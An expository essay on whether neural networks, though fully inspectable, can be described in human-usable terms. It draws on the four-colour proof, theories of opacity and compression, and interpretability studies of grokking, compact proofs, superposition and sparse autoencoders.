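# Describing a transparent but incomprehensible system in words people can use

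## Why seeing every part of a system is not the same as understanding it

A system is transparent when a person can inspect every part and step of it. It is comprehensible when a person understands it well enough to explain what it does, predict what it will do and say what would happen if something in it changed. Small machines are usually both, but an engineer can read every number inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, and still be unable to say what the numbers do. It is an open question whether people can describe such a system in words they can learn, combine and reason with. Work on this question draws on philosophy, information theory and experiments on the networks themselves. Mathematicians encountered the same gap between transparency and comprehensibility in 1976.

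### A proof that nobody can read through

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries never share a colour. Francis Guthrie guessed this result, now called the four-colour theorem, in 1852. Appel and Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976, and they explain their plan in their own account of the work.

Suppose some map needs five colours. Then there is a smallest such map, and the aim is to show that it cannot exist. In 1879 Alfred Kempe saw that a list of configurations, which are small arrangements of neighbouring countries, could show this if it met two conditions. The list has to be unavoidable, meaning that every map contains at least one entry. Each entry also has to be reducible, meaning that if the smallest map that needs five colours contained it, an even smaller one would exist, which is a contradiction. Kempe's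 list had four entries: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. The list was unavoidable, and he correctly reduced the first three entries, but his argument for the fourth was wrong, as Percy Heawood pointed out eleven years later. Appel and Haken repaired the argument with a list of 1,482 configurations.

They built the list by first giving each country the number 6 − *k*, where *k* is its number of neighbours. On the maps that matter for the proof, these numbers always add up to 12, so some countries have a positive number. The next step was to redistribute the numbers between neighbours by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country must still end up with a positive number. A list of all the local arrangements where that can happen is an unavoidable list.

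Their simplest example is short enough to follow in full. Assume that every country has at least five neighbours. Each country with exactly five starts at 1 and gives 1/5 to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. It ends at zero unless at least one of its neighbours has only five or six neighbours. A country with six neighbours starts at zero and receives nothing. One with seven starts at −1 and turns positive only if six of its neighbours have five neighbours each, in which case two of those six must touch. One with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, so it stays negative, and larger countries end even lower. So every such map contains either two touching five-neighbour countries or a five-neighbour country touching a six-neighbour one.

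Neither of those two arrangements is reducible, and the rules that finally worked differed from Appel and Haken's first attempt by about 500 modifications. A patient reader could check the rules by hand in a couple of months, but nobody could check the 1,482 reductions that way. The work took 1,200 hours on three computers, and the journal's referees tested the reductions by running their own program.

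In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof brings experiment, with its liability to error, into mathematics. As *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument, mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, to be expressible in a formal system, and to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, and confidence in it rests partly on the behaviour of machines.

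Paul Teller objected that a proof that a reader cannot follow is still a proof in the old sense, and that Tymoczko had confused the proof with checking it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered that long calculations by hand rest on the same sort of empirical trust. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the knowledge is partly empirical, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a human's. Later work supported the critics on the question of error. By 1997 other mathematicians had cut the list to 633 configurations, and a version in Coq, a program that checks proofs line by line, followed in 2005.

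The Coq version did not supply understanding, though. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) reports that everyone accepts the theorem, but no proof yet lets a reader say why four colours suffice. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as knowledge.

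Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler between local surveyability, the ability to check each step, and global surveyability, the ability to grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is rather good on global surveyability, since its plan fits into a few paragraphs. But nobody can say why a list with both properties the proof needs should exist, except that every entry on this one passed its test. Edward Swart, another early commentator, replied that if this disqualifies the four-colour proof as an explanation, it disqualifies every proof by cases, including those short enough to do in one's head. That seems right. The problem is one of degree, and computers just let mathematicians work through many more cases.

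In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result using more than 8,200 configurations, which, they remark, no human needs to look at. Their programs sort more than 2<sup>100</sup> possible neighbourhoods into groups and work through them in a couple of hours on a 256-core machine. They still intend people to read and understand everything in the proof except the running of the programs. They use a computer wherever the code for a case analysis is simpler to understand than the analysis itself.

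### What is inside a neural network

Neural networks also pair a short program that people understand with a very long product that they do not. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* illustrates the basic unit with the perceptron, a very simple network from 1958. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs one if the sum passes a threshold and zero otherwise. With only two inputs, reading the weights and threshold is enough to understand it. If each input is zero or one, both weights are 1, and the threshold is 1.5, the unit outputs one only when both inputs are one, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR.

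Larger networks stack units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The layers then transform these lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Activations change with every sentence, while the weights stay fixed as long as the model is in use.

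A training program, not a person, sets a neural network's weights. The weights start out random. The program runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, and nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They regard the weights and the elementary operations as a complete description of the network, yet they report that neither they nor anyone they know feels that they understand how it works. They cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights. They suspect that much of what it has learned cannot be compressed into a short description.

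### Which kinds of opacity an open network still has

Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* names three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy by a company or a state, which ends when the weights are published. The second is the observer's lack of technical skill, which a few years of study can fix. The third is machine learning itself, because of the mismatch between optimisation in a very large number of dimensions and what Burrell calls "human-scale reasoning". This mismatch remains even when the weights are public and the observer is skilled, and it is the one that troubles the people who built the system.

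(Designers also use "transparent" in nearly the opposite way, for a tool so familiar that its user stops noticing it and attends only to the task. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, separate this seeing *through* a device from seeing *into* it. Only seeing into matters here.)

Creel quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's standard definition of opacity, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that some writers treat opacity as a property of the system and others as the situation of the human facing it. Humphreys's definition involves both, so a network could become less opaque without changing if people learned more about it. There would be little point in looking for better words to describe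 the network if this were not possible.

Whether a network counts as opaque depends on which of its elements are "relevant". If they are the weights and the multiplications, then anyone with the file and enough patience can know them all, and the network is not opaque. Humphreys once suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could examine every step would make it transparent. Creel replies that a person could print out the thousands of cases in a computer-aided proof and check them line by line, but the job might take longer than a human life. Even a reader who finished would not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributes to the result. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton set a stricter requirement, that a person be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. This is better, but Creel points out that it concerns only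 one path from one input. A tangled program may still have one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message.

Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, with its hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages and found coding errors unknown to their field, even though everybody knew what the packages were supposed to compute. Cosmic rays also flip bits in balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code won't reveal these errors.

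When a network's weights, inputs and hardware are all open, run transparency takes almost no extra work, since an engineer can log every activation that a sentence produces. Structural transparency is partial. Creel grants that in smaller networks one can trace how each unit responds, but a map of the parts is little help when they are tiny, simple and very numerous. Open weights help least with functional transparency, because engineers know the learning algorithm but not the algorithm it produced, which is usually the one people are asking about. In the case of networks, Ananny and Crawford are right to complain in *Seeing without knowing* that discussions of transparency often equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it.

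### What usable words would have to do

A description of the learned algorithm needs words for things larger than a weight and smaller than the whole network. Lillicrap and Kording call this missing vocabulary an "intermediate language", and say that a useful one would let engineers write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training. That is a very high standard, and a vocabulary that fell far short of it would still be worth having. By a more modest standard, a vocabulary is human-usable if people can learn the words, combine them and make predictions with them.

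Experiments are needed to test whether a vocabulary helps people understand a system. The vocabulary can fail in three ways. People who have had the same lessons may apply a word to different cases. They may know two words but not understand them in combination. Or they may use the words fluently but predict the system's behaviour no better than people who never heard them.

The four-colour proof is a small success in describing such a system. "Unavoidable" and "reducible" take a few minutes to learn, and the phrase "an unavoidable set of reducible configurations" sums up the entire strategy. Heinrich Heesch, a mathematician in Hannover, also noticed some easily described features that had never been found in a reducible configuration. One was a country touching four countries of the surrounding ring, in a configuration of two or more countries with no smaller reducible one inside it. Appel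 and Haken called these features reduction obstacles. A person can spot one easily, whereas a computer once took 26 hours to show that a single difficult configuration failed the most mechanical test of reducibility. No one had proved that an obstacle rules out reduction, but configurations without obstacles had a very good chance of being reducible, and Appel and Haken planned their search around that. People could use these few terms to forecast, though not explain, the outcome of a computation that nobody could follow by hand.

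### Faithful descriptions and how to test them

A word can predict well and still misdescribe what goes on inside, because it may track something that only accompanies the real cause. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call an explanation faithful when it gives an internal state the role that state really plays in producing the output. Researchers usually test this by intervention, changing the state and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts.

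In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model could have used a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin", or it could have taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The researchers traced which features contributed to the answer. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. They find features with auxiliary networks such as sparse autoencoders. The trace showed that a "Texas" feature became active before the model produced "Austin".

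At that point the two-step explanation was only a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. If the answer had depended on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the swap should not have changed it.

This is about the best evidence available, but it has limits. The features belonged to a replacement model, a second network that the researchers had trained to imitate the original while keeping its own parts readable. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a good imitation may still misrepresent how the original works. Šekrst and Geld think the experiment reduces this worry, because the original model, not the imitation, produced "Sacramento", but doesn't remove it. The method also takes a great deal of human work for each prompt.

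The swap alone does not show that the feature stands for Texas. The result would have been the same if the feature meant "about to say Austin" and its replacement meant "about to say Sacramento". One way to distinguish the two readings would be to repeat the swap while asking for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas. If the feature stands for Texas, replacing it with the one for California should change the answer from Houston to Los Angeles. There would be no reason to expect that change if the feature meant "about to say Austin".

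## How much of a learned system fits into a short description

In the Texas experiment, researchers described one step in one answer in words. Describing a whole network this way would require words for everything it does, and the result might be nearly as long as the list of weights. How short a description can be, and how much it then misses, is partly a mathematical question. Existing theorems settle less of it than one might hope, but researchers have measured the answer for a few very small networks.

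### The argument that no short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording claim that nobody has so far understood a complicated system in a meaningful way without a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. Players have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that after a student has learned any small number of them, learning the rest would still improve her play a lot.

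An adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so no formula generates them, and people know similar things about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. A network that handles such objects as well as people do has to store all of this knowledge. A system with the full range of human skills should therefore be even harder to compress than one that only plays Go. Approximation does not help much either, because in complicated domains the more compressed systems tend to perform badly.

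Lillicrap and Kording add that researchers could not readily shrink a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs to classify, below about 100,000 free parameters. This figure reflects the techniques of 2019, and they noted a possible exception even then, so it is not a limit. Parameter count also doesn't measure how simply a network can be described. They acknowledge that a network with 100,000 parameters is no easier to read than one with millions. A very large network might also have a simple plan. Researchers have since produced more telling results by taking tiny networks apart and asking how short an account of the mechanism could be.

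The weak point in the argument is the step from what a network knows to how it works. A telephone directory barely compresses, because names don't predict numbers, but one sentence can explain how to use it, and from that sentence a reader can work out what would go wrong if the printer swapped two numbers. The facts about balloons may compress just as poorly. In the Austin example, the list of state capitals has no shorter form, but the route from city to state to capital fits on one line. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar division when they propose to explain brains by compact learning rules plus a mass of incompressible data, but they do not expect to find such a division inside the trained system.

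People who expect a short description of a learned system often point to gases, which can be described by temperature and pressure instead of atom by atom. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are all alike and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. A network's weights are more like the cells, since training adjusts each one separately. So a short account of the mechanism is possible only if training happens to produce some structure, and people have to look inside the network to find out whether it did. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually understand an ImageNet network, but they also suggest looking for a proof that this is impossible.

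### What the theorems about complexity prove

The obvious place to look for such a proof is the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov developed in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. A million repetitions of "AB" have a tiny complexity because one line of code can print them. Switching programming languages changes a string's complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every string.

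A file of weights is a string, so it has a Kolmogorov complexity too. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. But training does not pick weights at random, so this does not rule out a short program for a trained model's weights.

No program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose one could. Someone could then use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program would contain only the original program, a loop and the number one billion, so it would be much shorter than a billion bits. (If the original program is very long, she can pick a larger number.) But then it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

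There is no general method for finding the shortest description of a network. People can still find a short description of a particular network and check it by running it, but they usually cannot show that nothing shorter exists. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed system of axioms, there is a length L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its shortest description is longer than L. So nobody could prove that a given weight file has no description below some very large size, unless they first restricted what counts as a description.

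One complete description of a network consists of its training program, its training data and the random numbers it started from. If the data follow a simple rule, this description can be much shorter than the weights, and a computer can rebuild every weight from it. But it doesn't explain how the finished network works. Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time, which suits a reader with unlimited time. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which tries to base the study of networks on description length, notes that the standard measure assumes unbounded computing capacity and so models humans poorly.

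A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can know its outcome without simulating it, according to the summary of Stephen Wolfram's idea in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024). Physics is largely a search for shortcuts. For example, an astronomer can work out where a planet will be next year without following it day by day. Wolfram notes that some processes provably have no such shortcut, even though their laws are very simple.

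Lawrence and colleagues distinguish irreducibility from emergence, which they treat as relative to an observer. Protein folding is emergent for a chemist who cannot predict it from the amino acids, but not once she learns how. A network's behaviour may likewise be surprising only because the observer has not yet learned to predict it, so a failure to predict it does not show that it is irreducible.

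Irreducibility would also be less of an obstacle here than it seems. A network computes its next token in a fixed number of steps, which a computer can run quickly, so simulating a single case is practical. People need a shortcut when they ask about all possible inputs at once. Even then, a process with no shortcut to its exact outcome may have aspects that are easy to predict. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a particular day next year, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January.

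### Settling for most of it

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives a formula for weighing a model's length against how much it leaves unpredicted. L(*M*) is the number of bits needed to state the model *M*, and L(*D*|*M*) is the number needed to state whatever the model leaves unpredicted in the observations *D*. The model compresses the data if L(*M*) + L(*D*|*M*) < L(*D*), where L(*D*) is the number of bits needed to list every observation.

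The link between prediction and length comes from Claude Shannon, who measured information by surprise. An outcome to which the model gives probability *P* costs −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits. A certain outcome costs nothing, a coin toss costs one bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event costs about ten. A model that predicts well therefore leaves little to write down. According to Queloz and Beckmann, someone who is trying to understand a domain is looking for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

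L(*D*|*M*) + λL(*M*)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy. A physicist searching for one law may set it high, while an ethnographer who cares about the details of one culture may set it low. With λ = 1, the formula becomes the minimum description length principle from computer science. People want a model that fits future data, but they only have past data, and a complicated model can fit chance patterns in that data. Preferring simple models partly protects against this.

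Suppose a record lists 1,000 pressures in a boiler and whether the safety valve opened at each. A plain list of the outcomes takes 1,000 bits. A rule such as "it opens above 5 bar" might take 50 bits to state and get 950 of the outcomes right. There are about 2<sup>282</sup> ways to choose 50 exceptions out of 1,000 cases, so identifying them takes about 282 more bits. The rule and its exceptions together give every outcome in about 332 bits, a third of the length of the plain list.

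Suppose there is also a more elaborate rule that takes 200 bits and has only 20 exceptions, which take 138 bits to list. At λ = 1 the short rule's total is 332 and the elaborate rule's is 338. At λ = 2 the short rule's total is much lower, 382 to 538, but at λ = ½ the elaborate rule's is lower, 238 to 307. The data can't determine the right λ, which depends on what the person wants the description for and how much she can hold in her head.

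Most people would keep the 50-bit rule and drop the list. They would then be wrong 5% of the time, and the bit count does not show how much these errors matter. If all 50 exceptions lie very close to 5 bar, the valve opens slightly early or late, harmlessly. If they are the 50 highest pressures, at which the valve sticks shut, the boiler may explode. Both lists take 282 bits. In the dangerous case, a short clause, "but it sticks above 9 bar", would replace the list, but somebody content with 95% accuracy might never look for it.

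Philosophers of science have defended rules that are false in this way. Catherine Elgin calls a useful departure from the truth a "felicitous falsehood". Angela Potochnik similarly argues that scientists idealise to bring out the patterns they care about, so whether a falsehood is acceptable depends on their aims. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, which is not true of any real gas. It works well for the air in a tyre and badly for a gas that is about to condense. An engineer can rely on it because she knows roughly where it fails. A short description of a network needs a similar warning about where it fails, which an average accuracy does not provide.

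Queloz and Beckmann think that λ is high for people partly because people have to deal with one another. An expert earns trust by showing quickly that she understands, and a teacher has to get her understanding across in a lesson. Neither can do much with a million parameters. A system trained only to predict has no such need. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect it to end up with what they call opaque understanding, high predictive power in a model too complicated to communicate, and they place today's neural networks and large climate models there. (They put the historian's understanding of a war at the opposite corner, with simple models and modest predictions.)

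If that is right, networks are hard to describe because nothing in their training rewards being easy to describe. A clear description may still be possible, but people should not expect to get one without effort.

### Short descriptions that explain nothing

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin said, in nearly those words, that understanding is compression, and Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a careful version of this view in a 2018 paper, *Understanding as Compression*. Wilkenfeld argues that a person understands something to the extent that she can generate useful information about it from a small amount that she has stored. By that standard, a student who derives her exam answers from three principles understands more than one who memorises them all, even if both answer every question.

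Queloz and Beckmann object with an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler compressed the records into three laws. Those laws also predict where Venus will be on nights when Brahe never looked. A stenographer could have compressed the same records by rewriting them in shorthand, but nobody would have learned more about the planets from the result.

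Wilkenfeld can partly answer this, since his view can still rank Kepler above the stenographer because Kepler's laws generate far more information than Brahe's catalogue holds. But the stenographer still gets some credit for producing the same positions from fewer symbols, and it is hard to see what she has understood about the sky. Queloz and Beckmann say that she has exploited the structure of the notation. They say the same about the program that makes a .zip file, which finds repeated strings and common symbols without any understanding of what the text is about. For them, understanding means having a mental model that captures how the parts of a domain depend on one another. Such a model makes compression possible but is not the same as compression.

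For anyone describing a network, it seems better to treat compression and explanation as separate things. An engineer who stores each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the file to a quarter of its size without explaining anything about the network.

Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) uses compression to define when a pattern is real. By its definition, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than listing them bit by bit, even if no one has noticed the pattern. Dennett had beliefs in mind, which he took to be patterns of this kind in behaviour. He also allowed that two observers could pick out different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken, with one tolerating more errors for the sake of a simpler description. The two valve rules are an example. People who describe the same network in different words may not be disagreeing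 about it.

A description can also fail by having too few words. Ordinary logic uses "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that a single connective, now called the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. *A* ↑ *B* means "not both *A* and *B*". "Not *A*" becomes *A* ↑ *A*, and "*A* or *B*" becomes (*A* ↑ *A*) ↑ (*B* ↑ *B*). "*A* if and only if *B*" needs eleven strokes:

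((*A* ↑ (*B* ↑ *B*)) ↑ (*B* ↑ (*A* ↑ *A*))) ↑ ((*A* ↑ (*B* ↑ *B*)) ↑ (*B* ↑ (*A* ↑ *A*)))

Four years later Jean Nicod derived all of this part of logic from one axiom written in strokes, but hardly anyone could reason in this language. Queloz and Beckmann, who take the example from Paul Humphreys, use their formula to explain why. The stroke makes L(*M*) as small as possible, since the dictionary has one entry, but it raises L(*D*|*M*), because every sentence gets longer. They add that the stroke was still a real discovery about logic. It teaches a lot to someone who wants to know how the connectives are related, but not to someone who wants to check an argument.

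The lowest-level description of a neural network has the same fault. "Multiply", "add" and "apply a threshold" describe most of what happens inside the network, and these words are easy to learn. But explaining an answer with only these words takes millions of terms.

### A network that researchers explained almost completely

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With 113 hours on the clock, 55 + 71 makes 13, because the hand goes past 113 and starts again. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught modular addition to a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It had more than 225,000 weights, going by the sizes they give. It soon got every training sum right but kept failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes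 through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

By then the network was adding angles. The first layer turns each number *a* into a point on a dial with 113 marks, which it stores as the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/113. Consecutive numbers are *k* marks apart on the dial. The middle of the network combines the points for *a* and *b* into the point for *a* + *b*, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. The last step gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is at its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

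A single dial barely separates the right answer from the two closest wrong ones, which score 0.998. The network uses five dials, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. The wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ from dial to dial, so only the right answer scores high on all five.

Nanda and colleagues found that the five-dial formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the description does the task slightly better than the network. These results are good evidence for the description, but they also mean that it leaves out some untidiness in the network.

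The description also made training easier to follow. Knowing which frequencies to look for, Nanda and colleagues checked earlier versions of the network and found the dials forming gradually from about pass 1,400, long before the test results improved. The results jumped later, as weight decay, a pressure in training towards small weights, removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), other researchers have since explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that differ in how efficiently they use weights. They used this explanation to predict two new effects, then observed both. In one, called ungrokking, a network can return to memorising if its training continues on too few examples.

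In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues had worked out what goes into the network's layer of 512 neurons and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. To confirm what the layer did, Nanda and colleagues had to run it on every input, which does not shorten the description at all.

Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a related kind of network, which adds on a 59-hour clock and has a simpler attention mechanism. Other researchers had already found that such networks use a different method, nicknamed "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method above. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*. The midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite, so the neurons have to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that they do this by numerical integration.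 Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is proportional to the cosine the network needs. With this explanation, they could work out an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every input. The explanation also held for another 150 networks.

Both kinds of network add correctly, so "it does modular addition" describes both without distinguishing their methods. A plausible account of a network's internals can also fail a stricter check. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) re-examined networks trained on a more general family of operations and found that earlier researchers who claimed to have understood them had missed much of their internal structure. The paper's new account held for a large share of the networks, but many others did not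 fit it.

For the toy problem, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) both prove that idealised networks with wave-shaped weights will almost certainly add correctly if their layers are wide enough. The proofs confirm that the method can work, but not that a given trained network uses it.

### What a shorter explanation costs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure the trade-off between a short explanation and an accurate one. Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the cases, so the length of the proof measures how much the explanation helps.

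They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks all work in much the same way. They give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 different proof strategies. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Computing operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
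|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | about 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what each part does | about 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The middle proof shows that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof is another sixteen times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 more points. The networks are right 99.9% of the time in every row, but the explanation accounts for less of that success as the proofs get shorter, because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

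The quality of the explanation matters as well as its length. Among short proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified account more closely, although the correlation was moderate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, but they do not test whether a person can follow it. Even the shortest proof in the table takes about two million operations, so, as with the four-colour proof, people can grasp the plan but leave most of the steps to a machine.

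Gross and colleagues also ran into a problem that could matter more for large networks. Any simplified account of a network leaves small errors in each part. In practice these errors mostly don't accumulate, but a proof has to include a reason why they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices one by one and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why the errors stay small. If they are right, part of what makes a network reliable would have no short explanation even when the task itself is simple, which would give Lillicrap and Kording a better argument than the one about balloons. Gross and colleagues suggest that analyzing the typical case instead of the worst case may help.

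They had to devise their proofs by hand for one small task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for many layers. For a 33-million-weight model that writes simple children's stories, the method gives meaningful guarantees for single layers of neurons but none for the whole model.

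One source of error is that features interact. At a typical neuron, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of the total input from all features, so a proof that treats features one at a time leaves out most of what the neuron responds to. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 80% but made the reconstruction of the model's activations about 20% worse. In another test, which kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance that its full set of features could recover, and one trained with a lighter penalty retained 63%. Like these proofs, a vocabulary that names features one by one describes the model well only where the features act separately.

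## Which internal parts a word can name, and whether they match human concepts

A word for something inside a network has to refer to some part of it. In the Dallas experiment that part was the "Texas" feature, a direction in the space of activations. Other researchers might have divided the same activations differently and found some parts that people have no word for. Naming the neurons would be simpler, because the network has a fixed set of them.

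### Why single neurons are poor candidates

A neuron is one unit in a layer and outputs one number. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that this seems to be rare in large language models. A neuron can also respond to a mixture of things that no ordinary word covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of code and proper names, depending on the context.

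The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which two neurons have to record whether red, green or blue is present. The network can space three directions evenly around a circle, with red at (0.87, 0.5), green at (−0.87, 0.5) and blue at (0, −1). The second neuron then outputs 0.5 for both red and green, so it doesn't stand for either colour alone. A later layer can still detect red by multiplying the two outputs by red's coordinates and adding the results, which gives 1 for red and −0.5 for green or blue. The layer can then treat negative numbers as zero.

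The trick works as long as the colours rarely appear together. If red and green are both present, their coordinates add up to (0, 1), and each colour reads as 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the sum is (0, 0), and the colours can't be recovered from it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested this by training small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Many features of language are rare, because any one sentence involves very few of the things a model can represent. Common features interfere with others more often, so they may need directions that overlap less with the rest.

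If this is right, words should name directions instead of neurons. But a space has infinitely many directions, so someone has to find the ones that matter.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 of them on GPT-2, a small language model whose activations have 768 numbers. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 features.

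The autoencoder takes in an activation **x**. For every feature in the dictionary, it computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and adds a constant. It then keeps the 64 largest results and sets the others to zero. What remains is a list **f** of strengths, nearly all of them zero:

**f** = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>**x** + **b**<sub>enc</sub>)

Here W<sub>enc</sub> holds the weights, **b**<sub>enc</sub> holds the constants, and σ is the step that switches most features off. Each feature also has a direction, which is a list of 768 numbers. To rebuild the activation, the autoencoder multiplies each of the 64 directions by its strength and adds them up, along with another constant:

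**x̂** = W<sub>dec</sub>**f** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the rebuilt activation **x̂** close to **x**. Versions that do not fix the number of active features add a penalty for having many, and minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λS(**f**)

where S(**f**) grows as more features switch on. This looks like Queloz and Beckmann's formula, with an error, a cost for complexity and a λ that somebody has to choose. But the penalty only counts the features that one activation uses. A dictionary with a million entries costs nothing extra, although a person would have to learn a million words.

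Nothing in this procedure rewards features that people can read, as Šekrst and Geld point out. The names come afterwards. A person or a language model looks at the passages where a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. (Natural language autoencoders do without a dictionary and turn the activation directly into English.)

Researchers score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether a feature's label was enough to distinguish 100 passages on which the feature was active from 100 on which it was not. The average score in their dictionaries of about 32,000 features was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

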